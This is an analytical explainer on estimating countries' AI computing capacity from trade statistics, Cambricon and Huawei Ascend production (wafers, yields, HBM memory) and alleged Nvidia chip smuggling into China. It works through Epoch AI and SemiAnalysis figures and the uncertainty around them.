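The AI Chip Imports explorer, which Epoch AI launched on 27 October 2026 and updated on 12 November, is the broadest attempt to turn customs records into national totals. It combines customs data from around the world with data on domestic production. Epoch estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

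Anyone who works out national shares in this way has to take several steps:

1. Estimate how much of each country's trade under the broad codes consists of AI chips.
2. Subtract what the country sends on to others, which leaves the chips that stayed.
3. Convert the value of those chips into compute.
4. Add the chips that the country makes for itself, since these never pass through customs.

Countries' shares of computing capacity are easier to estimate accurately than totals. If the analyst assumes prices that are 20 per cent too high everywhere, every country's estimate is too low by the same proportion and the shares don't change. Errors that affect one country more than another do distort the shares. China is the obvious case because it bought so many H20s, which gave far less computing capacity for the money than the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere.

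The explorer's own figures also show that China's chips are weaker. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that reproduces some of those figures, reports that China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but less than 10 per cent of their total computing power. The average chip China received was therefore about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

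The 72 per cent is an average over a period in which the American share rose. According to Banyan Hill, the United States received roughly 60 to 63 per cent of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Recent years account for most of the total because the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the newest figures are right, China may be receiving less of the new supply than its 10 per cent share suggests.

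These shares are based on where the chips are, so the 10 per cent measures something different from the roughly 5 per cent of leading compute that Chinese companies own.

### Goods that pass through

Subtracting re-exports (goods that a country imports and sends on unchanged) is the step most likely to go wrong for China, because so much of its trade passes through Hong Kong. According to OEC, Hong Kong imported $61.2 billion of processors and controllers in 2023, more than mainland China did. Adding Hong Kong's imports to the mainland's would count many chips twice.

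Suppose a trader in Hong Kong buys $100 million of Taiwanese servers and sells them to a company in Shenzhen, on the mainland, for $105 million.

| Whose statistics | What they show |
|---|---|
| Taiwan, exports | $100 million to Hong Kong |
| Hong Kong, imports | $100 million from Taiwan |
| Hong Kong, re-exports | $105 million to mainland China |
| Mainland China, imports | $105 million of goods made in Taiwan |

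If Taiwan exports $100 million of servers to Hong Kong and a trader there re-exports them to mainland China for $105 million, recorded world exports rise by $205 million. Subtracting Hong Kong's re-exports from its imports gives minus $5 million because of the trader's margin, though Hong Kong can't hold a negative number of servers. An analyst would do better to subtract quantities where customs publishes usable ones, and to treat the mainland and Hong Kong as one territory where it doesn't.

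Treating Hong Kong and the mainland as one can also mislead. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 counts as about one H100e, so estimates of China's capacity could differ by some 600,000 H100e depending on whether the analyst includes the chips in Hong Kong. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, while UN trade data list it separately.

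Some chips bound for China now pass through the United States first. The January 2026 rule lets companies export certain chips to China from the United States but not re-export them from a third country, according to Wilson Sonsini, and EMSNow reports that a laboratory in American customs territory must test them before export. An H200 that TSMC makes for a Chinese customer therefore enters American import statistics before it enters China's. An analyst who forgot to subtract the onward export would count the chip in both countries.

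American trade with Mexico creates a similar risk. Waugh found that Mexico is a key partner for both imports and exports of AI-related goods. A chip might go from the United States to a Mexican factory as a computer part and come back inside a server. American import totals would then include its value at least one extra time, under a different code.

### Comparing both ends of the trade

Any legal shipment between two countries should appear in the exports of one and the imports of the other, and comparing the two sets of figures is known as mirror statistics. The method is especially useful for studying a rival that publishes little about its own hardware, because it can't stop its trading partners from publishing their exports. Much of China's infrastructure is opaque, for example, so the Federal Reserve treats Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds.

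One country's import records seldom match the other's export records exactly, even when everyone is honest. Most countries include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports. The United States leaves them out of its published import values too, according to the technical site AI Analytics. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. Importers also usually report the country where the goods were made, while exporters report the country they are going to. In the Hong Kong example, China records $105 million of servers from Taiwan, and Taiwan records none to China.

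World totals for chip exports and imports do not match either. The American Enterprise Institute's $40 billion is 5 per cent of the $800 billion of chip exports that countries reported in 2023, but the institute calls the same sum 3 per cent of world imports, which implies reported imports of well over $1 trillion. Taiwan, the biggest exporter of advanced chips, is not listed by name in the standard international data, which include it in a category called "Other Asia, nes" ("not elsewhere specified"), as World Trade Atlas notes. Analysts who want figures specifically for Taiwan need its own statistics.

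In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Epoch AI, September 2026), Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments from Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Even if freight and insurance added 10 per cent to the Malaysian figure, they would explain just $60 million of the $3.2 billion difference.

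Smuggling would produce this pattern if the exporter hid the destination and the importer declared the goods honestly. The exporter has a reason to hide it, since sending restricted chips to China breaks American rules. The Chinese importer breaks no Chinese law by declaring a server, and may need the customs papers for taxes.

At least part of the gap could have an innocent explanation. Suppose a factory in Malaysia assembles a server and sells it to a dealer in Singapore, who sells it to China. China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded an export to Singapore. Recording imports by country of origin could also hide smuggling, because a Taiwanese-built server that passed through Malaysia might enter China's records as a product of Taiwan. Checking Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong would help distinguish the two explanations. Juniewicz's title uses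 the phrase "consistent with", which is about as strong a claim as the comparison can support.

At $36,000 per H100 in a server, $3.2 billion would buy about 90,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, so most smuggling must have taken other routes or not shown up in this pair of records.

### False declarations and late figures

A mirror comparison can catch a false declaration only if the export and import declarations differ. If a smuggler describes AI servers as ordinary computer parts at both borders, the totals match and the servers are counted with other goods under a broad code. If the smuggler gives the right code but declares a tenth of the real value, an estimate based on value will include only a tenth of the chips. Goods carried across a border in a suitcase may never enter the statistics.

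Individual shipping documents reveal more than monthly totals because they can name the companies and describe the goods. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records for chips bound for forbidden buyers. It counted only chips mentioned explicitly in the documents or trade data, and says its findings are almost certainly an undercount. It also cites press reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore-based computing provider, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. National statistics would spread that sum across several countries and codes without naming the company.

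Publication delays vary widely by source. The press had reported Taiwan's April 2025 figures by 12 May. Epoch AI's explorer, which combines many countries' records, had data up to June 2026 when it appeared in late October. OEC's figures, published in March 2026, stopped at 2023. Sales have grown so fast since 2023 that OEC's data leave out most of the world's present capacity.

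## Estimating the chips that a rival makes itself

Customs records and foreign sellers' accounts don't cover the chips that a country makes for itself, and how much outsiders can learn about those chips depends heavily on who makes them. The chip designer Cambricon is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, so it has to publish annual reports. Huawei isn't listed and doesn't publish how many AI chips it makes, so analysts estimate the number from the materials that go into them.

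### Cambricon's annual report

Cambricon's main AI chip is the Siyuan 590, which SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures for it. In its annual report for 2025 the company disclosed that it had sold 117,436 units of all its products. Some of those were "edge" chips, small processors that go into devices outside data centres and add almost nothing to a country's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates how many there were by working back to 2024:

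1. Production grew by 409.84 per cent in 2025 to 127,673 units, so Cambricon made 127,673 ÷ 5.0984 = about 25,000 units in 2024. Other analysts, including the market research firm IDC, put shipments of the 590 that year at about the same number.
2. Sales grew by 201.57 per cent, so Cambricon sold 117,436 ÷ 3.0157 = about 38,900 units in 2024. If 25,000 were 590s, the other 13,900 were edge chips.
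3. Edge chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 470 yuan each.
4. At the same price, the 3.39 million yuan of edge revenue in 2025 came from about 7,200 chips.
5. Subtracting those from 117,436 leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s.

Each 590 counts as about 0.26 H100e, so Cambricon's sales in 2025 added about 29,000 H100e to China's capacity.

This method assumes that every unit Cambricon produced in 2024 was a 590. The production figure covers all the company's products, so the assumption holds only if the 13,900 edge chips it sold that year all came from older stock. The assumption may be wrong, but the error would be small. Even if Cambricon sold twice as many edge chips in 2025 as the calculation suggests, the estimated number of AI chips would fall by less than 7 per cent.

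Cambricon also disclosed that its largest customer provided 79.1 per cent of its revenue in 2024. Many observers believe this was ByteDance, which reportedly bought about 20,000 of the 590s that year, or 80 per cent of 25,000. The two percentages are close, although 20,000 is a round number and the customer's identity is a guess. The price is also plausible. Cambricon's 2025 revenue works out to about 58,800 yuan per chip (roughly $8,500), and large buyers often get a discount on the market price, which the press reported as 60,000 to 80,000 yuan that September.

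The chip's speed is less certain than the number sold. The ratio of 0.26 comes from a press report of the 590's speed at 8-bit arithmetic. A slide attributed to Cambricon's co-founder gives a 16-bit speed about 0.35 times an H100's. At that ratio, the same chips would equal 38,000 H100e, a third more than at 0.26.

### From wafers to working dies

For Huawei, analysts start from the factory:

- chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

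Yield is the share of a wafer's dies that work. Huawei's older Ascend 910B contains one processor die, and the newer 910C contains two, each about 665 square millimetres. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 dies of that size.

Suppose that SMIC uses 5,000 wafers a month for Ascend dies. That would be about a ninth of its advanced capacity at the end of 2025, which *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) conservatively puts at 45,000 wafers a month. A year's 60,000 wafers would hold 4.8 million dies, but many of them wouldn't work.

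A single defect can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, yield drops exponentially as the die gets bigger. Epoch AI gives an example in its 2026 report on Huawei's chip roadmap: if a phone processor of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70 per cent, an 800-square-millimetre die made on the same process has a yield of only 12 per cent. The same rule gives these yields for a 665-square-millimetre Ascend die:

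- If the phone processor's yield is 70%: 0.70^(665 ÷ 137) = 18%
- If the phone processor's yield is 80%: 0.80^(665 ÷ 137) = 34%

A modest improvement in the factory nearly doubles the number of Ascend dies, so the estimate is very sensitive to yield. Outsiders can only guess at SMIC's yield.

A finished AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as working dies. HBM consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of HBM, in eight stacks of 16 gigabytes. Patel and his co-authors at the research firm SemiAnalysis expected China's largest memory maker, CXMT, to produce about two million stacks in 2026. The table combines that supply with the 60,000 wafers.

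| Yield | Working dies | 910Cs that the dies allow | 910Cs with two million HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 480,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| 18% | 864,000 | 432,000 | 250,000 |
| 34% | 1,632,000 | 816,000 | 250,000 |

Once yield passes about 10 per cent, further improvement adds no 910Cs, because the memory runs out first. Beyond that point, a doubling of SMIC's yields would not justify doubling the estimate unless the memory supply had grown as well.

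Huawei cut the two dies in the Ascend 950, its main chip of 2026, to about 400 square millimetres each, and Epoch AI thinks that yield was the likely reason. A wafer holds about 143 of these smaller dies. At the defect rate that gives the 910C's dies a yield of 18 per cent, 35 per cent of the smaller dies would work, so each wafer would provide enough for about 25 chips, compared with seven 910Cs. A 950 has about 50 per cent of the rated speed of an H100, while a 910C has nearly 80 per cent, but a wafer of 950s would still provide more than twice as much computing capacity as a wafer of 910Cs.

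Analysts also have to match wafers to the year in which their chips are finished. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, according to a JP Morgan estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, while TSMC takes about three months for similar chips. Most of the Ascends that Huawei finishes in 2026 therefore come from wafers that SMIC started between May 2025 and April 2026, when it had less capacity than it will have at the end of 2026.

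### What the memory suppliers sold

Foreign suppliers' records of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) China bought are better than outsiders' information about Huawei's factories. On 2 December 2024 the United States announced controls on HBM exports to China and gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that South Korea's Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China that month. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives the same number and values the shipments at about $1.4 billion. With earlier sales and other suppliers included, China acquired about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if Huawei received all of them and wasted none.

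In its roadmap report, Epoch AI estimates how much of that stockpile Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the stacks and that one chip in five fails when Huawei's suppliers join the memory to the processor. A 910B uses four stacks.

- Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks
- Used in 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs: (1.2 million + 4.88 million) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks
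- Left over: 2.8 million stacks, enough for 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 910Cs

The remainder is sensitive to small errors because it is the difference between two large numbers. If Huawei received 70 per cent of the stacks instead of 80, it would have had only 1.5 million left, enough for 150,000 chips. The calculation also can't confirm how many chips Huawei made in 2025, since that number is one of its inputs.

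Smuggled memory is harder to count. Two distributors of Samsung memory publish their revenue every month, and analysts suspect that some sharp increases came from selling restricted HBM to China. Epoch AI assumes that revenue above the usual level came from smuggled HBM and divides it by a price of $15 per gigabyte. An extra $100 million of revenue would represent about 6.7 million gigabytes, enough for 52,000 910Cs. A distributor's sales can also jump for lawful reasons, and Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative.

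Another possible check is to take the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and subtract what American companies use. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes quarterly estimates of the HBM, advanced processor wafers and packaging that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon consumed in 2024 and 2025. The four companies used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, which left little for other buyers.

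However, the data don't cover Huawei, and subtraction is too imprecise to estimate its chip production. In 2026 Nvidia may have about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, so an error of 1.4 per cent in Nvidia's figure would be as large as Huawei's whole domestic supply.

### Dies that TSMC made for another name

Huawei has also relied on a stockpile of foreign-made processor dies. TSMC couldn't openly make Ascend dies for Huawei, which is on a US trade list that restricts it from receiving goods made with US technology. But TSMC made nearly three million dies to a design ordered by Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and they probably ended up with Huawei, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2025). An outsider with access to TSMC's order book would have found the correct number of dies, but with Sophgo listed as the customer.

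The mistake came to light when TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart for research, opened a Huawei 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Claims Journal (2025). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee* reports that TSMC has since acknowledged that it can know only so much about its final customers.

The possible penalty gives a rough idea of the value of the sales. American rules allow fines of up to twice the value of an unauthorised transaction, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay more than $1 billion. That suggests sales worth at least $500 million, in line with Epoch AI's figure of roughly $500 million for the wafers. When the article appeared, the US government had taken no official action against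 TSMC.

The TSMC dies make it hard to judge what China's own factories can do. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs in 2024 and 2025 together. Those chips contain 1.9 million dies, and Huawei would have needed about 2.4 million to make them if one chip in five failed during packaging. The TSMC dies could have covered either total.

Analysts disagree about how many 910-series dies SMIC supplied. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, thinks it possible that few or none came from SMIC. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though many of the dies would have to wait for memory. Counting finished chips can't show which view is right, because the total would be about the same in both cases.

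### How many Ascends in 2025?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs in 2025, a total of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. It combined other analysts' estimates to get this figure and did not build its own model of Huawei's factories. The table compares several of those estimates. Its last column uses the ratios in Epoch AI's totals, about 0.35 H100e for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C.

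| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 560,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein, an investment research firm | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 Ascends in all | | 150,000 at most |

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* adds an estimate of 300,000 to 400,000 chips from people familiar with Huawei's plans, and uses 400,000 910Cs (about 310,000 H100e) as a middle case. It also attributes a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025 to SemiAnalysis, but SemiAnalysis's own report gives 805,000 for that year. The report's lower figure, 250,000 to 300,000, was for the number of 910Cs that CXMT's memory could support the following year. Anyone who took the number from McGuire would wrongly believe that analysts agreed on a low estimate.

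Epoch AI preferred SemiAnalysis's count because it was much more detailed and SemiAnalysis specialises in semiconductors. The press had reported most of the other figures without explaining how the analysts reached them. The Commerce Department may also have been counting only chips made entirely in China, without TSMC's dies or Samsung's memory.

Huawei's revenue is some independent evidence for a higher count. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's 2025 revenue from AI chips at $7.5 billion. That comes to about $9,400 per chip for 800,000 chips, $19,000 for 400,000, or $37,500 for 200,000. Nvidia was getting less than $37,500 for an H100, which is faster, so 200,000 is probably too low for all Ascends. Choosing between 400,000 and 800,000 would require better evidence on prices.

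Epoch AI's published interval looks too narrow. Bernstein's estimate and McGuire's middle case both fall well below its lower end. Epoch AI's model allows for uncertainty about chip speeds and unit counts, but its counts stay close to SemiAnalysis's, so if SemiAnalysis misjudged the supply of memory, Epoch AI's estimate has the same error.

If the estimate is too high by the same factor as Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2, which was 1.8 times the disclosed number, Huawei made only about 300,000 H100e in 2025. At the other extreme, if Huawei had turned its whole share of the memory stockpile into 910Cs in one year, it would have made about 800,000 H100e, plus whatever it could make with smuggled memory. An interval starting near 300,000 would better reflect how little outsiders know.

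Rated speeds may also overstate the chips' performance. DeepSeek's researchers, whom McGuire cites, found that a 910C performed about 60 per cent as well as an H100, below the 77 per cent implied by the chips' rated speeds. Huawei hasn't published the 910C's speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed.

### Memory as the limit in 2026

In its roadmap report, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This time it models supply, by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. The 950PR and 950DT are versions of the Ascend 950 with the same processor dies but different memory.

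| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The total is less than 4 per cent of the computing capacity that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in the same year. Nearly 40 per cent of the total comes from 910Cs, which depend on foreign memory that Huawei can't easily replace.

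A shortage of one component limits production only while the chip's design needs that component. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026. They considered slower memory unsuitable for the leading language models. Huawei responded with the 950PR, which handles the stage of inference in which a model reads its input. That stage needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's estimate would be 750,000 chips, which fits the prediction.

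Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*. This agrees with Epoch AI's total, but the two figures are only partly independent because half of Epoch AI's total comes from a press report of Huawei's own target for the 950PR. Huawei could also miss that target.

Assumptions about timing affect the HBM estimate even more than the wafer estimate. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI treats 30,000 as the rate in December 2026 and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished Ascend. Its estimate of the chips that Chinese HBM can support in 2026 is a quarter of what it would be if it applied the December rate to the whole year and allowed no delay.

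More recent evidence suggests that even the lower figure may be too high. As of late November 2026, no Chinese company could make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT had sent samples of HBM3E, a recent type, to several chip designers, but only 20 to 30 per cent of its output worked, compared with about 70 per cent at the South Korean maker SK hynix. A smaller Chinese company, XMC, had been building an HBM line since early 2024, but no production had been confirmed. If Chinese HBM contributed nothing in 2026, Huawei's total would fall by about 120,000 H100e.

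The same article also contains contrary evidence, describing the 950PR's memory as HBM of Huawei's own design from a manufacturer that Huawei hasn't named. Epoch AI thinks the memory is something slower, partly because a purported photograph shows it too far from the processor for HBM. If Huawei has found a supplier of real HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips, memory limits its chip production less than Epoch AI believes.

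*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September Huawei moved the release of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters, while admitting that supply couldn't keep up with demand. Other designers want the same memory, including Cambricon, which aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output will reach about a million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

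### Sales of chipmaking equipment

To forecast production further ahead, analysts can look at the chipmaking equipment that China buys, because a factory has to install it before making wafers. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on this equipment in 2024. It had bought almost none in 2022, and by 2024 it was the world's fourth-largest customer. World Journal reports that Chinese chipmakers want to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030.

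Chipmaking equipment sets only a loose upper limit on the number of AI chips. If SMIC had used all 45,000 of its advanced wafers a month for Ascend chips, then even with a yield of 18 per cent it could have made enough dies for nearly four million 910Cs a year. That is about five times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total Ascend production in 2025, but SMIC uses most of those wafers for phone processors and other products. Chinese companies have also bought years' worth of machines before new export controls took effect, so a jump in equipment sales may come long before any rise in chip production.

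Equipment can also take an indirect route. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, lawfully sold SMIC about $1.4 billion of equipment between 2016 and September 2020, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*. After the US government began requiring a licence, the company sent partly built machines from Massachusetts to South Korea, finished them there and shipped them to SMIC. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* reports about $126 million of these illegal shipments between November 2020 and July 2022. An analyst who relied on American export records would have counted those machines as South Korean capacity.

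Sales of some chipmaking equipment may indicate what Huawei will make several years from now. Huawei plans to start stacking the processor dies of its Ascend chips in 2030, which requires special bonding machines. Besi, the leading maker of one type, publishes its revenue from China every quarter. Epoch AI found that China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. This is weak evidence about future Ascend production, because Besi also sells to companies in China that don't supply Huawei, and China's share can rise when sales elsewhere fall. Huawei's plan depends even more on another type of bonding machine, made by EV Group, but that company is private and publishes no accounts.

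## Estimating smuggled chips from the cases that come to light

Sellers' accounts list smuggled chips under the wrong country, which hardly affects a world total but can badly distort an estimate for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly 3% of the world's computing capacity and a third of China's.

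Nobody has a record of the smuggled chips that went undetected, so analysts have to estimate the total from known cases. Epoch AI made two estimates, one based on chips diverted from the legal supply chain and the other on chips offered for resale in China. Every smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree. Neither includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

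### The alleged cases

Epoch AI collected twelve alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, using indictments and press investigations, and left out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nine smaller cases | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Epoch AI's total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

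The rows don't add up exactly because the figures are rounded. Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the computing capacity, and no court has established the number of chips in either.

In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against three people linked to Supermicro, an American company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. Supermicro is not a defendant. The $2.5 billion covers everything that a company in Southeast Asia bought. Prosecutors explicitly say that $510 million of it reached China, in April and May 2025, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* uses only that figure for the case. With the same mix of chips, $510 million would be about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the figure in the table. But prosecutors also allege that most of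 the servers went on to China, so Epoch AI assumes a value between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

One of the three, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has not pleaded guilty and that the third defendant has not appeared in court. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't show how many chips reached China.

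The smaller cases are at different legal stages. Epoch AI takes its figure of 1,776 H100s for a company called Hao Global from a plea deal. In January 2026, one defendant in that case was awaiting sentence and two others were in custody, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In July 2026, Singapore announced fraud charges against three companies in the Aperia group. Mohan (2026), in *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips*, explains that the charges concern what Aperia officers told server makers about who would use the machines, so even a conviction might not establish where the chips went.

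### From cases to a total

The diversion estimate discounts the alleged cases for doubtful claims and then scales them up for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

- total = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the assumed share of smuggled chips that has become publicly known. Epoch AI draws the discounts and the detection rate at random from ranges, but the midpoint of each range is enough to illustrate the calculation.

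- Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 = 106,000 H100e
- Megaspeed, where Epoch AI assumes that between none and all of the 50,000 chips reached China: 111,000 × 0.5 = 56,000 H100e
- The other ten cases: 28,000 H100e
- All twelve, with a further discount of 20 per cent for inaccurate reports: 190,000 × 0.8 = 152,000 H100e

Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate is about 25 per cent. Its 90 per cent interval is 10 to 80 per cent, although a note to the study gives the upper end as 60 per cent. The table applies three detection rates to the same cases.

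| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is true | Total after the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 H100e | 1,520,000 H100e |
| 25% | 1,130,000 H100e | 610,000 H100e |
| 80% | 350,000 H100e | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The median is a little below the 610,000 estimated here, probably because the simulation also allows for doubts about each of the smaller cases. Changing only the detection rate reproduces almost that whole interval, so better information about the known cases would do little to narrow it.

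A fixed detection rate also makes the estimate jump whenever a new case comes out. At 25 per cent, each newly reported chip that remains after the discounts adds four to the estimated total. But a new case could mean either that there was more smuggling than analysts thought or that investigators catch a larger share of it, and a fixed rate allows only for the first possibility. After the Supermicro charges, ChinaTalk raised the minimum in its simulation, which increased its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

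### A rate borrowed from tax evasion and fraud

Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites rates of 25 and 33 per cent respectively. It considered these crimes better comparisons than drug smuggling because, like chip smuggling, they involve financial deception. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can also find earlier deals in old invoices, so the share of chips eventually detected can be much higher than the share stopped in transit.

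But the share of smugglers who are caught can differ from the share of smuggled chips that are found. Suppose two groups smuggle 50,000 chips each and eight others smuggle 2,000 each. If investigators catch only the two big groups, they have caught 20 per cent of the smugglers but found 86 per cent of the chips. Large schemes attract more attention, so a detection rate taken from studies that count offenders could be too low for chips, which would make the estimate of smuggled chips too high.

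Delays in discovery have the opposite effect, because fraud can take years to come to light. The alleged Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, and prosecutors announced charges about two and a half years later. Epoch AI published its study only four months after the period it covers, and thinks that over 70 per cent of the smuggled capacity moved in 2025. Much of that smuggling therefore had little time to appear in an indictment or a newspaper.

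Tax authorities can also check how much evasion they miss by auditing a random sample of taxpayers. Nobody has done anything similar for AI chips. Twenty-five per cent is a reasonable guess, but research on tax and fraud can't show whether the true rate is nearer 10 per cent or 50.

A better way to estimate the rate would be to find smuggled chips in China independently of the known cases and count how many came from those cases. Bloomberg found a small sample of this kind in November 2026, when it reported that a Chinese company had pledged 193 servers in a Shanghai data centre as security for loans. According to ServerNews' *Китайскую любовницу Дженсена Хуанга связали с контрабандой чипов NVIDIA в КНР*, 22 were Dell servers first sold to Aperia, which was already on Epoch AI's list. Another 52 were from Supermicro, and the other 119 were from the Taiwanese company Gigabyte.

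- If only the Aperia servers came from a known case: 22 ÷ 193 = 11%
- If all the Supermicro servers did too: 74 ÷ 193 = 38%

Both figures are within Epoch AI's range, but one data centre is not a random sample. Supermicro denies selling to the Chinese companies linked to the site, and nobody has shown that the 52 machines are part of the New York case. A few dozen such finds, with serial numbers, would be much better evidence than a comparison with tax evasion.

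### Counting sellers in China

The resale estimate doesn't need a detection rate for smuggling schemes. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and dealers have to be visible enough to attract customers, so journalists have been able to find them too. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. The *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops the following month and spoke to 11. One dealer described orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000.

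Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, and generally 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. It also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, while end users arrange the rest themselves. With the geometric mean of each range:

- Chips sold by dealers: 75 vendors × 1,560 chips = about 117,000
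- All smuggled chips: 117,000 ÷ 0.82 = about 143,000

The volume per vendor is the weak point, because the top of that range is almost 60 times the bottom. A few very large dealers can account for most of the market, and a reporter who phones 25 shops may miss all of them. The *Financial Times* reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in about three months of 2025, after the United States restricted the H20, and that one company sold about $400 million of them. Epoch AI allows for larger sellers in that period.

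This method can also count too many chips. Dealers may exaggerate their sales or advertise chips they don't have. If one dealer buys from another, both may report selling the same chip.

The resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages the random draws from the two methods, giving more weight to the diversion method because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e.

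The combined estimate's interval starts at 290,000, which is higher than the lower bound of either interval that went into it. Averaging narrows a range this way when the errors are independent, and some of these are. For example, a wrong detection rate doesn't affect the number of dealers in China.

Other errors affect both methods. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 280,000 chips in 2025 and that roughly half were Blackwells, which count as 2.5 H100e each. If all of them had been H100s, the year's total would be 280,000 H100e instead of 480,000. The *Financial Times* report on Chinese dealers repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers, so the resale estimate may include some of the chips that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case. The true interval is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

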